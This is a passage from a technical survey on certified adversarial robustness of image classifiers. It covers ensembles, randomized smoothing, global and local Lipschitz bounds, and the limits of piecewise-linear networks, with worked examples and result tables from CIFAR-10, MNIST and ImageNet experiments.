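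For example, a two-class ensemble might have two equally weighted members, each with a margin of 1. The first member's gradients fill the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and the second's fill the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). The first member certifies every δ with |δ₁| < 0.5, and the second every δ with |δ₂| < 0.5. The ensemble certifies the diamond |δ₁| + |δ₂| < 1. The largest l2 ball in each member's region has radius 0.5, while the diamond contains one of radius 0.71. Averaging the members' Lipschitz constants would not show this gain, because both constants are 2 and so is their average. Petrov and colleagues suggest using ensembles this way, to balance members that resist perturbations in different directions.

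The Minkowski sum can still be much too large, because it combines gradients that the members have at different inputs. Suppose h₁(x) = |x| − 1 and h₂(x) = −|x| − 1. Their average is −1 everywhere, so the ensemble never changes its prediction. But each member has slopes of −1 and 1, so the certificate at x = 0 covers only |δ| < 1. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) makes use of such cancellation. It bounds each member's margin with linear functions and adds their coefficients before taking a norm. It also optimises the weights, since equal weights cannot guarantee a gain when there are only a few models.

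### Three outcomes, and what agreement rules out

Petrov and colleagues compare the ensemble's certified region with those of its members and distinguish three outcomes:

- **Improvement:** the ensemble certifies everything that any member certifies, and more.
- **Intermediate:** the ensemble certifies everything that all members certify, but nothing that no member certifies.
- **Reduction:** the ensemble fails to certify some perturbations that every member certifies, and certifies nothing else.

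If all the regions are balls of the same norm, one of these outcomes must occur. Regions of other shapes can overlap in ways that fit none of these outcomes. An intermediate outcome can still raise the certified radius, as the diamond above does.

Suppose all members agree on the top class and the runner-up, and each uses a uniform certificate. Each member then has a single test, ρ_m(δ) < r_m, where ρ_m is the support function of its uniform set of gradient differences. The ensemble's test is the weighted average of these inequalities. Whatever the weights, δ passes the ensemble's test if it passes every member's and fails if it fails every member's, so the outcome is always intermediate (Theorem 4).

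There is little reason to average classifiers if their gradient sets are balls of the same norm. In an example from the paper, two members have Lipschitz constants of 0.5 and 0.2 and margins of 1 and 0.75, so their certified radii are 1 and 1.875. With equal weights, the ensemble's radius is 0.875/(2 × 0.35) = 1.25. The radius stays between 1 and 1.875 for any weights, and it is largest when the second member is used alone.

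Even if the members agree only on the top class, averaging cannot reduce the certified radius below the smallest member's (Proposition 6). A perturbation that every member certifies passes each member's test against each rival class, so it also passes the averaged tests. *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) proves a related result for Lipschitz constants, that at least one member's radius is no larger than the ensemble's. This guarantees only that the ensemble does at least as well as its weakest member, although the paper presents it as proof that diverse ensembles improve robustness.

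An ensemble can improve on its members when they have different runners-up. Suppose two members give three classes the scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), so each has a margin of 0.1. Their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has a margin of 0.25. If both members have the same uniform gradient set, the ensemble's certified region is 2.5 times as wide as theirs in every direction.

Proposition 8 shows that, for two members with different Lipschitz constants, some choice of weights brings an improvement if each member is more robust than the other against the other's runner-up and all remaining classes have low scores. Petrov and colleagues call this condition severely limiting. They see it as support for a training method from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which encourages members to differ in their scores for all classes except the correct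 one.

### When members disagree on the top class

Averaging can remove all robustness if the members predict different classes. With equal weights, scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) average to a tie, although each member has a margin of 0.8. Proposition 4 shows that any ensemble whose members disagree has weights that produce a tie. If we gradually shift all the weight from one member to another that predicts a different class, the ensemble's prediction must change at some point, and its top two scores are equal at that point. The certified radius is then zero, however smooth the members are.

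Disagreement between members can also increase the margin. Suppose two members give the scores (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.5). Each has a margin of 0.05, and their top classes differ. Their average is (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), which has a margin of 0.175 for a class that neither member predicts.

Requiring the members to agree would prevent reduction, but it would also remove the main reason for building an ensemble. If every member predicts the same class, the ensemble predicts it too, so averaging cannot correct an error.

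### How much the margin can grow

When all members have the same uniform gradient set, the ensemble's certified region grows or shrinks in proportion to its margin. Proposition 3 limits how large that margin can be for scores that are non-negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do. Let r be the largest margin of any member and K the number of classes. The ensemble's margin is at most

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

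Each member's top two scores add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so none of its scores exceeds (1 + r)/2. The ensemble averages its members' scores, so its top score cannot exceed (1 + r)/2 either. At least (1 − r)/2 remains for the other K − 1 classes, and the highest of their scores is at least the average, (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)). Subtracting this average from (1 + r)/2 gives the bound.

With ten classes and a best member margin of 0.5, the ensemble's margin can be at most 0.722. Nine members can reach this limit if each gives 0.75 to the same class and 0.25 to a different rival, since the average then gives each rival only 0.028. The certified region becomes 44% wider. The limit is 0.5 for a best margin of 0.1, a fivefold increase, and 0.944 for a best margin of 0.9, an increase of 5%. Averaging can therefore help most when every member has a small margin at the input. With only two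 members, the limit for a best margin of 0.5 falls from 0.722 to 0.625.

These gains depend on comparing the top class with each rival separately. The usual certification procedure for randomized smoothing estimates only the top score p_A and assigns all the remaining score to one rival, which gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the nine-member example, p_A is 0.75 for every member and for the ensemble, so the radius doesn't change. Under this procedure, averaging smoothed scores can never give a larger radius than the best member's, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

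### Experiments that smooth first and average afterwards

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used networks trained with different random seeds to show that ensembles enlarge certificates. Petrov and colleagues tested their theory, which leads to the opposite conclusion, on the same networks. They smoothed each network with Gaussian noise and averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. Since the noise determines the gradient set, all members share it, and only the margins determine the outcome.

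The CIFAR-10 ensembles combine six ResNet20 networks at each of three noise levels and were evaluated on 1,000 images. The ImageNet ensemble combines three ResNet50 networks and was evaluated on 500 images. The last four columns of the table give margins averaged over all inputs. The "best" and "worst" members are those with the largest and smallest margins at each input, while the "fixed" member is the same network for every input.

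| Ensemble | Improved | Reduced | Best | Worst | Fixed | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 3.9% | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0% | 4.1% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.4% | 10.2% | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Most inputs have the intermediate outcome. Reduction is much rarer than in a simulation with random scores for four classes, where it occurred in 43.2% of ensembles. Comparing the ensemble with its best member at each input sets a demanding standard, because the best member may be a different network each time. The fixed member is a fairer comparison, and it had a larger margin than the ensemble on more than half of the inputs in all four experiments. Petrov and colleagues therefore recommend using a single network if robustness is the goal.

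However, these averages include inputs that a network misclassifies. When all members agree, the ensemble's margin is at least the weighted average of theirs, so the lower averages must come from inputs on which the members disagree. On those inputs at least one member is wrong, but a large margin around its wrong prediction still counts as robustness in the table. In one ImageNet example, the three networks predict three different classes, all of them wrong. The smallest of their margins is 0.21, while the ensemble's is 0.0076. In a CIFAR-10 example, the members are split between "horse" and "deer", and the ensemble's margin is less than a tenth of the smallest margin among them. Petrov and colleagues suggest that people would hesitate over these images, and that the ensemble's small margin may be a sign of better calibration.

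### Averaging first and smoothing afterwards

Horváth and colleagues reverse the order. For each noisy copy of the input, they average the members' raw scores and record only the class with the highest average. The smoothed score of a class is the share of noisy copies on which the ensemble picks it.

The order of smoothing and averaging matters because only the top class is recorded for each noisy copy. If the scores themselves were kept, the order would make no difference, since both operations are linear. When only the top class is kept, combining the members before smoothing can correct individual errors on a noisy copy. Suppose there are two classes, and each of three members picks the right one on 80% of the copies, with independent errors. If we smooth first, the average score is 0.8, and the radius is 0.84σ. If the members instead take a majority vote on each copy, the majority is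 right 89.6% of the time, and the radius is 1.26σ. The gain disappears if all the members fail on the same copies. Voting lowers accuracy if the members' errors are independent but each member is usually wrong. For example, if each is right on 40% of the copies, the majority is right on only 35%.

This order can raise the margin without changing the gradient set, which depends only on the noise. The limits that Petrov and colleagues derive do not apply, because the smoothed score is no longer an average of the members' smoothed scores.

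Horváth and colleagues explain the gain in terms of variance. Noise makes the difference between the top class's raw score and a rival's vary from copy to copy, and a member errs when this difference becomes negative. Averaging k similarly trained members keeps the mean difference the same but multiplies its variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between members. If ζ is 0.5, for example, three members reduce the variance to 67% of its original value, ten reduce it to 55%, and no number can reduce it below 50%. In their experiments, three to five members gave most of the available gain.

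How much an ensemble gains depends on how its members were trained. The table below gives the average certified radius, with wrong predictions counted as zero, and the certified accuracy at l2 radius 1. The CIFAR-10 ensembles contain ten ResNet110 networks and use σ = 0.5, and the ImageNet ensembles contain three ResNet50 networks and use σ = 1. Consistency training penalises predictions that vary with the noise, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

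| Dataset and training | Average radius, one network | Average radius, ensemble | Certified at 1, one network | Certified at 1, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise only | 0.875 | 0.968 | 32.6% | 34.4% |

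On CIFAR-10, ensembling raises the average radius by 21% for the least robust members but by only 3% for those trained with SmoothAdv. This matches Petrov and colleagues' finding that robust members gain less, although their theory does not cover these ensembles.

An ensemble of ten also needs ten times as many network evaluations, so Horváth and colleagues gave a single network the same total by drawing more noisy copies of the input. This helped only slightly, except at radii too large to certify with the smaller sample. To reduce the number of evaluations, they tested in stages whether an input is robust at a chosen radius, drawing more copies only if the result was still unclear. Running the remaining networks only when the first few disagree saves further evaluations.

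*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) also combines the networks before smoothing, and reports little benefit from ordinary ensembles. On CIFAR-10 at l2 radius 1.5, certified accuracy rose from 21.9% for one SmoothAdv network to 24.2% for an equal-weight ensemble of three. Training the ensemble with the paper's own method, Diversity-Regularized Training, raised it to 30.3%. When two members both classify a noisy training input correctly, the method penalises the length of the sum of their margin gradients, which pushes the gradients to be short or to point in opposite directions. It also rewards large margins. On ImageNet, the method raised the ensemble's certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 26.2% to 29.0%, but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 55.2% to 49.8%.

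The motivation for this penalty is a theorem that uses the ensemble's actual gradient at x, so it accounts for cancellation that a Minkowski sum misses. Let r be the ensemble's margin and G the length of the margin's gradient at x. If β limits how quickly the gradient of each member's score can change, the ensemble is robust at radius R whenever

R·G + βR² ≤ r.

For smoothed scores, Yang and colleagues prove that β can be 2/σ². Since r is at most 1, the condition cannot certify a radius above 0.71σ, even if G is zero. The theorem therefore guides training, while the certified accuracies come from the standard smoothing procedure. Their analysis also treats the combined classifier's vote share as approximately equal to the average of the smoothed scores. This leaves out the correction of errors on individual noisy copies, which separates the two orders.

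Later papers also smooth combined classifiers. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the variance argument to members trained by different methods and derives weights for them. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies smoothed majority votes. *CEAR* (2026) certifies a weighted ensemble by using it in place of the single network in the standard smoothing proof.

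### Gains over a whole dataset

An ensemble can have higher certified accuracy than any of its members even if, at every input, some member does at least as well. Suppose three members each certify the correct class at radius 1 on two of three images, and each fails on a different image. Two members then certify each image, so a majority vote is correct and robust at radius 1 on all three, and certified accuracy rises from 67% to 100%. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they did not see higher average margins in their experiments.

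This voting certificate needs no gradient sets for the ensemble. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) uses it with weighted votes between two classes. It sorts the members by certified radius and finds the largest radius at which members with more than half of the total weight are certified. For three equally weighted members that agree and have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this radius is 0.2. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves that, if the available classifiers satisfy a condition on their certified accuracy, some weighted combination certifies every training example at the chosen radius, but the theorem gives no guarantee for new inputs.

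Averaging can also help without smoothing. An average of 1-Lipschitz networks is also 1-Lipschitz, so dividing its margin by the usual constant gives a valid certificate. *Boosting Certified ℓ_∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* reports a significant improvement for ℓ_∞ perturbations from combining small 1-Lipschitz networks.

Some ways of combining certified classifiers produce invalid certificates. A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first certified prediction. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) shows that the certifier for such ensembles is unsound. At an input x, for instance, the first member may fail to certify its prediction, so the cascade returns class A from the second member, certified within a ball around x. At another input in that ball, the first member may certify class B. The cascade then returns B, which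 makes its certificate at x invalid even though the second member's own certificate is correct.

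## Whether training can make a single constant enough

A single Lipschitz constant often certifies much less robustness than a network actually has. But training also shapes the network's scores, and two networks that make the same predictions can have very different Lipschitz constants. Gradient sets are therefore less useful if training can produce scores that a single constant certifies well.

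### Replacing local constants with a global one

Consider a classifier with one input x and two classes, which predicts the first class where a score difference f is positive and the second where it is negative. Let f equal −1 up to x = 1.4, rise with slope 10 to reach 1 at x = 1.6, stay there until x = 4.9, and fall with slope −10 to reach −1 at x = 5.1. Around each of the inputs 0, 3 and 7, f is flat out to a distance of 1, so a local constant certifies a radius of 1. The global constant is 10, which certifies a radius of only 0.1.

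We can replace f with g, the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes (1.5 or 5), with the same sign as f. g gives the same predictions as f everywhere, but its slope is always 1 or −1, so its global constant is 1. At the three inputs, g equals −1.5, 1.5 and −2, so the global constant certifies radii of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that a similar replacement exists for any finite set T of inputs. Suppose the local constants certify radius ε throughout T, meaning that |f(x)| > εK(x) at every x in T, where K(x) is the local constant in the ball of radius ε around x. Then some function g with global constant K_G makes the same predictions on T and satisfies |g(x)| > εK_G there.

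The proof first shows that two points of T with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would have to receive both predictions.

Next, assign every input to the nearest point of T, which divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest wall between two cells whose points of T have different predictions. Define g(x) as d(x)/ε, with the sign of f at the point of T nearest to x.

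The global Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. If x and y lie on the same side of the walls, their distances to the nearest wall differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If they lie on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses a wall, so d(x) + d(y) is at most ‖x − y‖.

It remains to show that every point of T is more than ε from the walls. Any point z on a wall is equally far from two points p and q of T with different predictions, and no point of T is closer. Since p and q are more than 2ε apart, z is more than ε from both. Therefore |g| exceeds 1 on T, while εK_G is at most 1. The printed proof uses a separation of ε in this step, which would give half the required distance. Using the 2ε separation from the first step corrects this error.

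With more than two classes, the predicted class gets the score d(x)/ε and every other class gets 0. The certificate must then use the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores, which is 1/ε for any pair of classes. Adding the two scores' separate constants would give 2/ε and halve the certified radius.

The proof uses the local constants only to show that predictions don't change within ε of each point, so the theorem also applies if gradient sets or any other sound method shows this. The theorem doesn't apply to regions of other shapes, such as the unbounded regions that gradient sets can certify.

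### The distance to the boundary as a score

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* extends the result from a finite set to all inputs while keeping the original decision boundary. It defines a certification method as complete on a class of functions if, for every decision boundary in the class, the method certifies exactly the robust inputs of at least one function with that boundary. Certification with a global constant is complete on the class of all Lipschitz functions.

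The proof gives the predicted class a score equal to the distance from x to the decision boundary, and every other class a score of 0. Every score difference then has Lipschitz constant 1, and the margin equals the distance to the boundary. The constant therefore certifies a ball with that distance as its radius, which is the largest ball any certificate can give.

Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to have this property for two classes. They also show that the score difference equals the signed distance near the boundary if it is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout an open set containing the boundary. This condition cannot hold everywhere in the one-dimensional example, because g has a kink at x = 3.25, halfway between the two boundary points.

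Even for a signed distance classifier, a gradient set can certify perturbations outside this ball. For example, if the score difference is linear, the set certifies every perturbation that keeps the input on its side of the boundary.

### What the theorems leave to training

The completeness result does little to help certify an existing ReLU network. The replacement makes the same predictions, so its certificates would also be valid for the original. But computing its scores requires the distance to the decision boundary. Anyone who knew that distance could decide whether a given ball contains an adversarial input, and this decision problem is NP-complete.

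The Voronoi construction is easy to evaluate, but it gives every new input the prediction of the nearest point in T. If T is the training set, the result is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem does not cover its accuracy on new images. If T is the test set, building g requires the test images in advance.

Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a suitable network, and that the computed bound on its constant may be too loose even if it does. They test this with GloRo Nets, which add an output meaning "not certified" to an ordinary network. If c is the predicted class and L_j the constant of class j's score, this output equals the largest value of

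f_j(x) + (L_j + L_c)ε

over the rivals j. In the three-class example from the first section, the scores are 6, 4 and 1 and every constant is 5. At ε = 0.1 the extra output is 4 + 10 × 0.1 = 5, so the network still returns A. At ε = 0.3 the extra output is 7, and the network abstains.

Because "not certified" is never the correct label, an ordinary classification loss penalises the network whenever it fails to certify the correct class. Training can reduce this penalty by increasing the margin or lowering the constants. GloRo Nets bound these constants by multiplying the layers' spectral norms.

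On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the upper bound from about 12 million for a standard network to 15.8. Leino and colleagues also found lower bounds by searching for pairs of inputs between which the score difference changes steeply. The table compares the upper and lower bounds for three GloRo Nets.

| Dataset | Global constant, upper bound | Global constant, lower bound | Local constant, average lower bound |
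|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The local and global constants are equal in the Voronoi construction, but in the trained CIFAR-10 network the average local estimate is only 23% of the global upper bound. Part of this gap may arise because the search for local constants becomes harder with more inputs and can miss steep places.

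Using 11.0 in place of 15.8 would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The six-point difference indicates how much accuracy may be lost because the product of norms is loose, though a certificate based on 11.0 would not be valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) trains against a tighter semidefinite bound for this reason.

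In principle, a single Lipschitz constant could certify every image in the usual benchmarks. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity* notes that images of different classes in these datasets are much farther apart than twice the radii that papers usually certify. Even LipNeXt falls well short of certifying every image.

### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

One obstacle is that the distance to a boundary usually has curved level sets, while most certified networks, including those with ReLU or MinMax activations, are piecewise linear. MinMax outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair of values. The constant L certifies a radius of exactly ε at inputs where the margin equals εL. In a piecewise-linear network, these inputs form flat pieces, but the inputs at distance ε from a corner of the boundary form an arc.

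For example, the score difference max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant 1, and its boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At the input (1, 1) the margin is 1, so the constant certifies radius 1, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance 1.41.

A gradient set does not certify a larger ball here. The gradients of max(x₁, x₂) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the set certifies every perturbation whose coordinates both exceed −1. This region extends without limit upwards and to the right, but the largest ball centred at zero that fits inside it has radius 1.

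*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* proves that even exact local constants are incomplete on piecewise-linear networks. Such a network has finitely many gradients, so its local constant changes only in jumps as the input moves, while the margin changes continuously. If two neighbouring inputs are both at distance ε from the boundary but have different local constants, their margins are almost equal, so these constants cannot both give a radius of ε. If the local constant is the same at all inputs at distance ε, it certifies no more than a global constant, and the argument about corners applies.

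The same limit applies to gradient sets, because they certify the same balls as exact local constants.

A single constant can fail to certify more of the robust inputs near a corner when the corner has more dimensions. With d inputs and the score difference max(x₁, …, x_d), consider the cube in which every coordinate lies between 0 and ε. The constant does not certify radius ε anywhere inside this cube, but only inputs within ε of the origin lack that robustness. These non-robust inputs fill 79% of the cube for d = 2, 52% for d = 3 and 0.25% for d = 10. These volumes do not show how often real images lie near such corners.

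Extra units can approximate the missing curves. The paper tests this on two-dimensional points arranged around a right-angled corner so that an ideal boundary would make every point robust at radius ε. Two hidden units can represent that boundary, but a trained network with 20 units could not follow the points closely enough to certify all of them. A network with 200 units certified nearly all. This is a toy problem, and the paper cautions against extrapolating from it.

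Training also pushes a network to round off corners only near its training points. A correct and robust prediction on a test image near another corner may therefore fail certification. The paper recommends smooth activation functions, which would let the network represent curved level sets directly.

### Training against local bounds

Another option is to reduce the local constants during training and certify with them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, compute a local bound fast enough to use at every training step. They use interval arithmetic to find hidden units whose output stays constant throughout the ball around an input. They remove each such unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Removing a row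 or column cannot increase a spectral norm, so this bound never exceeds the global one.

The two-unit network h(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 shows the effect. Its first weight matrix is the identity, with norm 1, and its final weights (2, 1) have length 2.236, so the global bound is 2.236. In the unit ball around the origin, the first unit is always off. Removing it leaves a final weight of 1, so the bound on that ball falls to 1.

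To make more units constant, Huang and colleagues use the capped ReLUs described earlier and add a loss term that encourages units to stay in their constant ranges. They report that the method can remove more than 45% of rows and columns.

The local bound helps much less if training didn't use it. BCP, an earlier training method, combines a global constant with interval bounds. Applying the local bound to a CIFAR-10 network trained with BCP raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%. A network trained with the local bound reached 54.3%, or 51.0% when certified with the global constant alone.

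Local bounds also take more computation, because every input needs its own spectral norms. For one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, power iteration took 137 steps on average. The program can skip images that the global constant certifies (51.0%) and images that the network misclassifies with or without an attack (35.2%), so only the remaining 13.8% need local bounds.

Stopping power iteration too early during training can ruin the certificate. A network trained with two power iteration steps from a random start had 76.7% accuracy on unperturbed inputs but only 0.5% certified accuracy.

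### Linearity grafting and set-based training

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* substitutes fixed-slope linear functions for some of the ReLUs that may switch on or off. It prioritises units with wide input ranges and large outgoing weights because these loosen the next layer's bounds most. It then fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples.

Such a replacement can increase the exact local Lipschitz constant even if the new slope is at most 1, although the paper states that it cannot. For example, 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) has slopes 0, −1 and 1, so its constant near the origin is 1. Replacing the first ReLU with x gives 2x − ReLU(x + 0.5), which has slopes 2 and 1 and a constant of 2. A weaker statement holds for interval enclosures, which cannot widen when one unit's slope is fixed between 0 and 1 and the ranges of the other slopes stay the same. In the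 example, the enclosure shrinks from [−1, 2] to [1, 2].

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, use the term "gradient set" for gradients of the training loss, whereas S contains gradients of the class scores with respect to the input, for a network whose weights are fixed. Their method encloses all the outputs that a network could produce for inputs in a given region and assigns each possible output its own loss gradient, which backpropagation uses to update the weights. Choosing these gradients to point towards the centre of the enclosure makes the enclosure smaller.

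A small output set does not imply a small S. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) varies by only 0.02, but its slope reaches 10. Koller and colleagues verify their networks by enclosing the outputs directly, so they don't need a bound on the slope.

### Certified accuracy compared

Huang and colleagues provide the closest comparison between global and local training. The table gives certified accuracy for ReLU networks against l2 perturbations. Each row uses the same type of training loss in both columns.

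| Dataset and l2 radius | Training loss | Without the local bound | With the local bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | BCP | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BCP | 51.3% | 54.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | BCP | 20.0% | 20.7% |

The local bound raises certified accuracy by 0.7 to 5.7 points in five rows. However, Leino and colleagues report better ReLU results with a second version of the GloRo loss, which weights accuracy and robustness separately. It gives 51.9% on MNIST, 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and 15.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Compared with these figures, the local bound's advantage with a GloRo loss shrinks to 3.9 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and the local bound does worse on Tiny-ImageNet.

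The activation function makes a larger difference. GloRo Nets with MinMax certify 62.8% on MNIST, 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, all with global constants. Huang and colleagues report 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on Tiny-ImageNet for MinMax networks trained with local bounds, but give no MNIST result. A network with orthogonal layers, also certified by a global constant, reaches 59.2% on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points below the local-bound result.

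The MinMax network trained with local bounds on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 70.4% of images under attack at radius 36/255. A better certificate for that network, including one based on gradient sets, could therefore add at most 9.7 points to its certified accuracy.

LipNeXt's 81.7% on the same dataset and radius shows that a single constant can support much higher accuracy than the 2021 networks achieved. This result doesn't show that global training is better than local training, because LipNeXt also used generated images and none of these papers trains a comparable network with local bounds.

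In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Leino and colleagues, randomized smoothing certifies 64.2% and their GloRo Net certifies 58.4%. However, randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee, and it took more than ten hours to certify the test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the GloRo Net.

Linearity grafting and set-based training both target l-infinity perturbations, so their certified accuracies aren't directly comparable to the l2 figures above. On CIFAR-10, the grafting experiments use an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The l-infinity ball of this radius contains perturbations with l2 length up to 111/255, but it excludes a change of 36/255 to one input value, which the l2 ball allows.
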